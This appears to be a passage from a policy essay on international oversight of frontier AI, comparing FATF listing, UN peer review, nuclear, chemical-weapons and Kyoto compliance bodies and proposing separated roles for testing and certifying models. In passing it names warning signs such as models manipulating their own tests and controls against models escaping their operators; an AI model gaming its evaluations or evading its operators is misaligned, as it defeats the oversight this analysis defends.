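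Economists disagree about the size of the effect. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller fall, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, inflows would fall by $325 million to $650 million each quarter. To separate the effect of the list from that of earlier bad news, they also looked for a sudden drop at the date of listing and found one of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

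The earlier studies they survey had more mixed results. A study of 38 tax havens and another of 126 countries found no consistent effect, though both used data too coarse to show what happens around the date of a listing. A study of monthly bank messages found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments. On balance, the evidence suggests that listing has a real but moderate cost. Only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list.

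None of this shows that listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui measured the movement of money through banks, and launderers may have switched to other routes. Lewis himself says that action against money laundering "remains largely ineffective".

The cost also falls unevenly. Lagarda and Verastegui found it concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. The June 2026 grey list, in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), had 22 entries, including Haiti, Kenya, Nepal and Yemen. None was an FATF member in its own right. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the FATF removed four of them in October. FATF members Turkey and South Africa have both been on the list, but no G7 country has.

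### Human rights, reactors and airlines

The UN's Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, works quite differently. Every member state has its human rights record reviewed every four or five years, and any other member may take part. The review is a meeting of three and a half hours, in which the other states share 140 minutes. If a hundred of them want to speak, each gets 84 seconds. They make recommendations, and the state under review says which ones it supports and "notes" the rest. Nobody rates the state or decides whether a criticism was true.

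The review's main achievement was that for years every state took part. Lane (2026) argues that participation is no longer universal because some states have refused to cooperate or have withdrawn. The United States did not attend its own review in November 2025.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers civil nuclear power plants. Every three years, each member writes a report on its own safety arrangements. Other members send written questions and discuss the answers confidentially in groups at a meeting in Vienna. Nobody inspects a reactor under the convention, and a weak report brings no penalty.

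Japan's case shows how little peer review can achieve. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires members to keep their nuclear regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power, but Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted it. Japan kept this arrangement through four review meetings between 1999 and 2008, and created an independent regulator only in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. The other members were well placed to see the conflict of interest, but they had no way to make Japan end it.

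The secretariat of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, audits states itself instead of relying on peer review. Since 1999 it has checked how well each state supervises its airlines, aircraft and airports. Some auditors are on loan from governments, but they work for ICAO during the audit and follow its standard questions. ICAO publishes scores and any "significant safety concern" that a state fails to fix promptly.

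In 2015 ICAO published a safety concern about Thailand. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand rechecked its airlines' certificates, and ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017. As with the FATF, the international body made a finding and others imposed the consequences.

| | Who examines the state? | How far can the state control the result? | What follows a bad result? |
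|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | A few experts from other members, with FATF staff | It needs broad support to change the text | Public listing, after which banks pull back |
| Universal Periodic Review | Any UN member that wants to speak | It chooses which recommendations to support | Public criticism |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other members, using the state's own report | It writes the report | Criticism in a closed meeting |
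| ICAO audits | Auditors working for the secretariat | It can comment and promise repairs | A published concern, after which other states may restrict its airlines |

ICAO's design comes closest to satisfying the rule against judging one's own case, because a professional auditor who works for all the members has no home country to protect in most audits and will not be audited in return. However, the secretariat depends on member states for money, so it has the most to lose by offending the largest contributors.

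### Do reviewers spare their friends?

The Universal Periodic Review is useful for studying bias because it records who criticised whom, and about what. Terman and Voeten (2018) used these records to compare how states treat their strategic partners and other states. States were less likely to criticise their partners, but when they did, the partner accepted the recommendation more often than it accepted substantially identical ones from states with weaker ties. Comparing such similar recommendations makes it less likely that partners did better simply by asking for less. It can't rule out that partners agree in private beforehand on what one will say and the other will accept.

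Using data from the same review, Terman and Byun (2021) found in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* that the bias depends on the subject. States tend to criticize rivals on subjects that threaten the target government's hold on power, and to raise safer subjects with allies. Counting criticisms would miss this pattern, because an ally could make many of them while avoiding the subjects that threaten the government.

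For AI, this suggests that British reviewers of the United States might say a good deal about chatbots and children but very little about the National Security Agency's early access to models. Chinese reviewers might do the reverse. But if both urged Washington to publish its framework for testing models, Washington would be more likely to listen to the British.

A biased review can still be useful. Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, found that people involved in the Universal Periodic Review and the UN's expert committees on human rights thought the review was better at putting pressure on governments and the committees were better at helping them learn. A government may care more about criticism from another government than from an expert, even when the expert is fairer. But accuracy matters more for a verdict on whether a model is dangerous than for a general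 appeal to behave better.

### Does peer review obey the rule?

Peer review satisfies the rule in its plainest form when other states write the findings. It also answers Hobbes's parity argument better than most arrangements, because each state accepts the same scrutiny it gives others. The Convention on Nuclear Safety satisfies the rule less well, because the state under review supplies nearly all the evidence.

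But a reviewer who will be reviewed later has a stake in the current case. It may go easy on a country in the hope of a favour or for fear of revenge. Judges at The Hague also have loyalties, and usually vote for their own side, but the country whose case they hear will not later sit in judgment on them.

Suppose the FATF drew five assessors at random, each from a different one of the 39 members not under review. The chance that any particular member supplied one of them would be 5 in 39, or about 13 percent. A country that went easy on Canada would therefore be unlikely to have a Canadian on the team that later reviewed it. If only the United States and China reviewed each other's AI, the chance would be 100 percent, and each would know that the country it was judging would judge it next.

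Two governments that review each other might fail each other every time, and nobody would learn anything from the results. Or they might pass each other every time, which would suit them both but leave everyone else exposed to the risks. Routine passing is harder to notice because it looks like cooperation.

Members of large groups can trade favours too, since every FATF member debates every report. But the assessors' text stands unless nearly all of them want to change it, so a favour from one or two friends doesn't achieve much.

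### Who are the peers of an AI power?

The FATF has many possible assessors because every country has banks. Few countries have a frontier AI developer, so the possible reviewers of a leading power are its rival, its allies and countries that lack the technology.

A rival state has the knowledge and the motive to examine another state's AI models closely, but it would also like to find fault and to learn how the models work. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing each see the other as the problem. A September column in Jewish World Review says Chinese officials need persuading that AI safety "is not another name for holding China back". They would be unlikely to believe that if American reviewers failed a Chinese model.

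Allies can review each other more closely. In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes agreed to look for weaknesses in models by attacking them together, and to share test data, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Britain has expertise, but it depends on American companies for access, and Terman and Voeten's results suggest that an ally would withhold criticism more often than it should.

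Countries without frontier developers have less to gain from a false result in either direction, though many want access to the models. They mostly lack people who know how to question a testing team, but this can be partly fixed. The FATF makes its assessors pass a training course, and U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes how low- and middle-income countries take part in the FATF's peer reviews. A Kenyan or Brazilian official can ask who is able to stop a frontier model's release, and notice if nobody answers, without knowing how to build one.

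A mixed team would be better than any of these alone. It might have one member from the rival, one from an ally and three from countries without a frontier developer. The rival would look for faults that the ally might overlook, and the other three could outvote both. There could also be a rule that the team's text stands unless the wider membership agrees to change it.

Rival clubs could keep peer review from being impartial. China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries in July 2026, according to Project Syndicate's *Geopolitical rivalry is slowing global AI regulation*, while the international network of testing institutes doesn't include China. If each club reviewed its own members, every leading power would be judged by friendly states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) summarises a discussion whose participants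 generally wanted independent evaluators beyond the government institutes. Such evaluators could serve both clubs if both gave them access.

Sanctions are harder to copy than review teams. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model* recommends the FATF as an example for the G7's process on AI, but concedes that the FATF's lists don't transfer easily. Listing hurts countries that need foreign money, but the leading AI powers are the countries that need foreign AI least, so the pressure would have to come from their customers. Other governments could agree not to buy models for public services from a country that refused review. That would be a much weaker threat than losing access to banks in New York, and governments that depend on American models might not carry it out.

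### Wagman's pact

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's authority on money laundering, proposed a safety pact between the United States and China in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, September 2026). The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, or models getting better at manipulating their own tests. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards, each country would slow or pause specified kinds of development before the dangerous ability arrived. The pact would not set a general speed for AI development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the rational choice.

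The September article appeals to Wagman's international experience to argue that cooperation doesn't require trust, but its core is a bargain about when to brake. An earlier article from May, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026), draws explicitly on financial peer review. In it, Wagman called finance a better model for AI than nuclear arms control and cited the FATF as the example. Countries would agree on broad norms and turn them into criteria about real-world outcomes. Independent expert panels would then assess both companies and states, and those that failed would face increasingly serious consequences. Wagman considered an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient, and wanted a wider coalition such as the G20.

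The two articles fit together well, because the September pact needs somebody to decide whether a warning sign has appeared, and the May panels could do it. Without them, the United States and China would each judge whether their own research had sped up too much. Anthropic's dispute with METR over whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed shows how much room there is for disagreement on that question, even between parties on good terms.

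Wagman wants panel members from both the public and the private sectors, whereas FATF teams consist mainly of officials. Including the private sector would weaken the panels because many of its experts on frontier AI work for frontier developers or hope to. Unless the panels excluded these experts from cases about their own company or its competitors, the companies would again be judging cases in which they have an interest.

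### What could a first AI review cover?

A first review could follow ICAO's example and examine how a state supervises its developers, which doesn't require access to secret models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that American-Chinese engagement can usefully make each side more aware of which safety practices the other uses. Most of those practices can be described without revealing how to build anything.

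Reviewers would rate rules and results separately, as the FATF does. To rate the rules, they could ask whether the state has a published threshold for dangerous capabilities, whether anyone outside a company can delay its releases, and whether the head of the national testing institute can be fired for an unwelcome finding. To rate the results, they could ask how often officials have used their powers and what happened when a developer objected. A state that could stop a release but had never questioned one would rate well on its rules but poorly on its results unless it could show that it had examined releases.

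Incident reporting would be another good subject for peer review. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, suggests that developers should report serious incidents within about 72 hours, as other dangerous industries do. Reviewers could check that against real cases. For example, a team reviewing the United States could ask whether any American rule required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner about the Medicare break-in. The team wouldn't need to see the agent's code to do this.

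Reviewers could check the quality of testing without access to a secret model by asking every national institute to run the same test on a model that anyone can download. Suppose the test has 200 questions and seven institutes get scores between 55 and 60 percent, while an eighth reports 20 percent. Chance would normally move a score near 57 percent by about 3.5 points either way, so the eighth institute has almost certainly failed to draw out what the model can do. This would work like the back-checks in Gujarat. An institute might still try harder in the shared exercise than it does on a model from its own country, so a good score would show only that it can test well.

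Peer review would have to leave some subjects until later. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that both powers want AI systems to do what their creators intend, but that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, have military or intelligence value. No American agency will show a Chinese official its classified hacking test. Controls that keep models from escaping their operators or helping with biological weapons are a more promising place to start. The FATF already lets countries redact documents and makes assessors sign confidentiality agreements, but the designers of an AI review would have to assume that some assessors report to their intelligence services anyway. Assessors should therefore never receive model weights, training methods or the questions in a biological weapons test.

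FATF's timetable would need to change most. FATF now plans to review each country every six years and gives it three years to correct its faults. Anthropic's METR dispute lasted about three months, and by the end the models in question were out of date. An AI review could examine a country's institutions in depth once and then check them every year, with incident reports in between. It would still show other countries only whether the supervisor was any good. It would not clear or stop any particular model, just as an audit of the American aviation system would not have found the fault in the 737 MAX.

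## What separation of roles would satisfy the rule?

Peer review can show whether a government supervises its developers well, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular model may be released. The rule against judging one's own case excludes some candidates for that job but doesn't determine which of the rest should do it, so a regime can divide the five roles (writing the threshold, testing, certifying, deciding disputes and imposing remedies) in many ways. Treaties on nuclear material, chemical weapons and greenhouse gases each divide the roles differently, and all three have had serious problems.

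### Nuclear inspectors and their Board

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the standard terms. Each state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium. The agency's inspectors check those accounts against their own measurements, then report how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

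IAEA inspectors are fairly well protected from the states they inspect. The agency's Statute bars them from taking instructions from any government, and its members fund the agency jointly. But a state must approve each inspector by name, and if it keeps refusing, the agency can only complain to its own Board. In 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors.

The Board consists of 35 governments. The Statute reserves ten seats for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and the outgoing Board decides which members qualify. The Board can, by a simple majority, find that the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, and report the state to the UN Security Council. The state may join the discussion. If it has a seat on the Board, nothing in the Statute's article on the Board requires it to recuse itself.

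In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. South Korea had a seat on the IAEA's Board at the time, and the Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Ten months later the Board made such a finding against Iran, which had no seat, and South Korea voted for it. South Korea's experiments were much smaller and it had cooperated, so the Board may well have been right both times. But Iran could still object that one of its judges had avoided the same finding while sitting on the Board.

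The agency's worst failure was in its testing role. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the war they learned that Iraq had been working on a bomb in other buildings, some of them at a site they had been visiting. The inspectors were independent and honest, but the accounts they confirmed left out the work on the bomb.

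In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but full inspections had not resumed.

The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. They also sit on the Board, so the countries least subject to inspection help judge everyone else. The leading AI powers would presumably want the same terms.

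### Who may stop a chemical weapons inspection?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bars the two states in a dispute from voting, but only at one stage. A member that suspects another of cheating may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry it out. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can call it off, and only if three-quarters of its 41 member governments decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Under Article IX, neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in that decision.

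Blocking the inspection takes 31 votes, three-quarters of the Council's 41 members. If both parties sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them decline to block it. Making inspection the default helps at least as much as the high voting threshold, because the inspection goes ahead even if the Council is deadlocked or slow.

The bar does not cover the Council's later review of the inspectors' report, in which both parties may take part, or its other business. In 2018, after a nerve-agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain. Both countries voted on the proposal, which failed by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

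Members often accused each other of cheating in the convention's first 25 years, but nobody requested a challenge inspection, so the fairest voting rule in any of the three treaties has never been used. A government that requests an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and invites a request in return.

When Syria used chemical weapons, other members of the OPCW acted without the Security Council. Russia had vetoed the renewal of a Council investigation in 2017, so in 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's staff identify who was responsible for attacks. The staff blamed the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote. They could do this mostly because no OPCW member has a veto.

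### Kyoto's ten members

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emissions targets for richer countries, came closest to having a court. Countries reported their own emissions, and teams of foreign experts checked the reports. Experts could not review their own country or one that funded them. If a team raised a problem, an enforcement branch of ten people ruled on it. Governments elected the members, but the members served in a personal capacity and had to disclose any conflict of interest and stand aside. A ruling needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from countries with targets and a majority of the others.

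Several members worked for their governments, so it wasn't always clear what serving in a personal capacity meant. A note for the committee, the UNFCCC's *Summary of relevant case law on conflict of interest* (2010), collects rulings from similar cases, including the one on Judge Elaraby. It also sets out an International Criminal Court rule that would suit an AI panel: a challenged judge may comment on the challenge but takes no part in deciding it.

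In 2008 the branch suspended Greece from emissions trading because its emissions records were poor, and readmitted it seven months later, after Greece had fixed them. Bulgaria and Ukraine were later suspended and readmitted in similar circumstances. Croatia appealed against a ruling about its baseline, but appeals went to a conference of all the member governments, which still hadn't decided when Croatia withdrew the appeal more than a year later.

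Canada's emissions were far above its target when it announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011, and it left before the final count. It objected to the cost of the target and not to the enforcement branch, so its withdrawal isn't evidence that fair judges drive countries away. But having a fair judge did not persuade Canada to stay. The United States had never ratified the protocol, so the branch had no power over it.

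| Role | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the threshold | Member states | Member states | Member states |
| Test | The state keeps accounts and agency staff check them | OPCW inspectors | The state reports and foreign experts check |
| Certify | 35 governments, including any with a stake | 41 governments. The parties can't vote on blocking an inspection | Ten people serving in a personal capacity |
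| Decide disputes | Arbitrators, but not on the Board's findings of non-compliance | The members, or the International Court of Justice if both sides agree | The same ten, with a narrow appeal to all members |
| Impose remedies | The Board, then the Security Council | All members, then the Security Council | The same ten |

### Four conditions

These treaties, together with the troubles of licensing boards and hired auditors, suggest four minimum conditions for an AI risk regime:

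1. No subject certifies itself.
2. No party votes on its own case.
3. The tester does not depend on the tested for pay or access.
4. The loser has an appeal.

The first condition is strict, but it applies only to the final approval of a model that may be dangerous. Developers could still run most of the tests and fail their own models whenever they liked, much as states keep their own accounts of their nuclear material. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) similarly says that developers' reports on themselves don't replace outside verification. The condition must also cover the choice of which models need approval, or a developer could do what Boeing did with MCAS. A treaty could base that choice on something outsiders can measure, such as the computing power used in training.

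The ban on a party voting in its own case is also strict, with one exception. As with judges ad hoc, each side may have a member if the two offset each other and neutral members have the deciding votes. Two leading powers that want the same verdict should count as one party, as states with the same interest do at The Hague. Some nuclear agreements between the IAEA and two states offer another solution. According to Fisher (2023), each of the three parties names an arbitrator, and those three must unanimously choose two more. In an AI tribunal built this way, the American and Chinese appointees would hold two of the five seats.

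There is more room to bargain over the tester's independence. Developers can fund the testing as long as somebody else collects the money and assigns the testers, which is roughly what worked in Gujarat. They can also have some say over access. A developer could reasonably turn away an inspector who was about to join a competitor, but it must not gain by turning everybody away. The nuclear agreements let the Board act when the agency "is not able to verify" that nothing is missing, so doubt counts against the state. An AI regime would likewise treat a model that no outsider could test as one that had not passed.

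An appeal can be quick, limited to a few grounds, and heard after the order takes effect. Under the nuclear agreements, for example, the Board may call for urgent action even while a dispute is going on. But the appeal must be heard by different people from those who made the decision, and it must be open to others besides the developer. If a panel wrongly clears a model, the governments of the people it endangers need a way to object.

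Measured against these conditions, nuclear safeguards do well on testing but badly on voting and appeals. Kyoto's branch meets the first three conditions and has a weak version of the fourth.

### Proposals for the United States and China

Recent proposals for AI focus mostly on the testing role. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It starts by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check, such as "Nobody used this data centre to train a model above a certain size in March" rather than "Our models are safe". It then discusses three complementary ways to verify claims, through oversight, proof and infrastructure, and acknowledges that some are readier than others.

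Proof is especially useful for meeting the third condition, because a mathematical proof comes out the same whoever pays for it. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. An American developer could use it to convince a Chinese inspector that it had run a particular test on a model before release. The inspector would still not know whether it was the right test or whether the score was good enough. A judge would have to decide those questions, so better verification can narrow a dispute but doesn't remove the need for a judge.

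Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in Just Security on 18 November, argue that states can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Independent audit meets the third condition if neither the developer nor its government can end the audit. It meets the first only if the auditor's finding is binding. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published the day before, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. If they are right, both countries have a reason to sign, but each would still need to know whether the other was keeping its word. If each decides that for itself, the agreement is fragile, as Hobbes expected.

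*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to detect large clusters of AI chips, states that it does not cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, or what should follow when someone detects a violation. Without a separation of roles, a government would be judging itself at both points.

Earlier treaty drafts go further on who decides. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. This would meet the conditions if the two leaders could not vote on their own compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when risks are unacceptable. It comes closest of these proposals to a full separation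 of roles. But the institutes belong to governments, so the American institute would have to stand aside from cases about American models. China is also outside the existing network.

### One model under three designs

The differences show up most clearly in a doubtful case. An American developer is about to release a model. The threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points in the share of novices who can produce a workable plan for dangerous biological work. The developer tests 60 novices, of whom 30 work alone and 30 use the model. Six of those working alone succeed (20 percent), as do 15 of those using the model (50 percent). The measured rise of 30 points is above the threshold, but the trial is small. The standard error of the rise is √(0.2 × 0.8/30 + 0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 12 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 53 points.

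Under self-certification, the developer runs a second trial, which gives 18 points. The two trials average 24, and the developer clears the model. Nobody has lied, and pooling two trials is normally good practice. But the developer would probably not have run a second trial if the first had given 18. If the model's true effect is 30 points, repeating the trial only after a failure raises its chance of passing from about a third to a little over 40 percent.

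A hired auditor would see both trials and might notice that the novices in the second had half as much time. The auditor would tell the company's board and recommend a larger trial, and the board could either order one or accept the average. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the American think tank Third Way, discusses a stronger version in which licensed private verifiers vet models before release, an idea that also appears in draft bills in Congress. The company would then no longer issue its own certificate, but if it could choose its verifier, it would have a reason to look for one willing to accept the average. The paper's other option is to let CAISI decide, which doesn't depend on clients but works for the developer's home government.

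With full separation, member states agree in advance on the threshold, the size of the trial, the time allowed and which side loses if the result is unclear. The developer must report the first result and hold the release. Staff of an international agency then run a trial with 330 novices, funded by a levy on all developers. They find a rise of 27 points with a standard error of about 5, so the true figure probably lies between 17 and 37. A panel of seven, none from the United States or China, rules on the result. If the panel follows the nuclear agreements, the model passes only when the agency can show that it is below the threshold, and here the agency can't. The developer must then add safeguards, but it may appeal.

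| Role | Self-certification | Hired auditor | Full separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the threshold | The developer, which wants a number it can meet | Usually the developer | Member states, before anyone has tested the model |
| Test | The developer's staff, who may own its shares | The developer's staff, checked by an auditor who wants another contract | Agency staff, whose pay the developer can't touch |
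| Certify | The developer, which gains from a pass | The developer, after reading the auditor's report | Seven people with small and varied stakes |
| Decide disputes | Nobody | The developer's board, which owes its loyalty to the company | A separate tribunal, which other countries can also use |
| Impose remedies | The developer | The developer | The American government, which would prefer a pass but didn't make the ruling |

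Full separation has drawbacks. If the larger trial and the ruling take two months and the model would earn $500 million a month, the delay holds up $1 billion in revenue for the developer. The burden of proof would also fail some models that should pass. With 330 novices, a model whose true effect was 18 points would usually fail because the range would still extend above 25. Member states could pay for larger trials or accept more risk, and they should choose when they write the threshold, before they know whose model it will affect.

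The design also leaves enforcement with an interested government, but other countries will be able to see whether it has carried out the ruling.

### Secrets, deadlines and experts

Developers and governments will object that outsiders can't be trusted with their secrets. The nuclear agreements limit inspectors to the minimum information they need, and let them study sensitive designs on the state's premises without taking copies. AI testers could work the same way, but good testing may require the most sensitive information. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that tests of how a model behaves can't establish what the newest rules ask for, and calls for evidence about the model's internal mechanisms as well, which would be valuable to competitors. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations,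 adds that the brokers' regulator FINRA, a popular template for AI regulation, has never had to handle findings that were themselves national security assets. Separation will probably be possible for biological risks, which testers can study largely by using the model, long before it is possible for hacking.

Slow reviews are less of a problem if the right thing happens when a deadline is missed. OpenAI has proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If CAISI could finish four evaluations a month and companies submitted six models, two would be released unexamined, and a government that disliked the scheme could weaken it by cutting CAISI's staff. The chemical weapons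 treaty has a much shorter deadline, but when it expires the inspection goes ahead. An AI treaty could likewise keep a doubtful model on hold when the deadline passes, and let the developer take an overdue case straight to the appeal tribunal so that the agency couldn't delay it indefinitely.

Experts are scarce in both leading powers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in each country the people able to test models are not the people with authority. But full separation would require many experts only for the testing role. Panel members have to weigh evidence about a trial, as judges and medical regulators routinely do, and they can call the developer's engineers as witnesses.

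The neutral body could also stop being neutral. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry, but the Council on Foreign Relations describes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests gradually move closer to the industry's. In an international body, capture by governments seems more likely. A statute that copied the IAEA's reserved seats for the most advanced members would give permanent seats to the United States and China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, calls for guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power, and notes that many of the necessary tools don't exist yet. Single fixed terms and published reasons would help. So would the separate tribunal, because anyone who wanted to control the outcome would have to capture two bodies.

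### If the leading powers refuse

No drafting can remove the objection that states may refuse to join. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts that in September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight, but that was easy to do while the United States was refusing it.

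The two governments have made a little progress since then. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the government to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying such limits. Neither the agreements nor these proposals include a judge.

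*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the OPCW attract members by helping them with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry, and suggests sharing safe AI applications in the same way. That could bring in Kenya or Brazil, but it would do little to attract the United States and China, which already have the applications. They would more likely join because each wanted a check on the other, and Canada's exit suggests that they would leave if membership became too burdensome.

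A group of other countries could start without them by agreeing on a threshold, setting up a testing agency and a panel, and buying only models that the panel had cleared. Developers might refuse to give the agency access. Their models would then not be cleared, and the group would have to decide whether it was willing to do without those models.

If the leading powers offered to join in return for concessions, the other states would do better to accept weaker enforcement than to let those powers vote on their own cases. Kenya's health minister could use an honest ruling against an American model to keep it out of the country's hospitals and laboratories, even if Washington ignored the ruling. A clearance that the American delegate had helped to pass would be much less useful to the minister.
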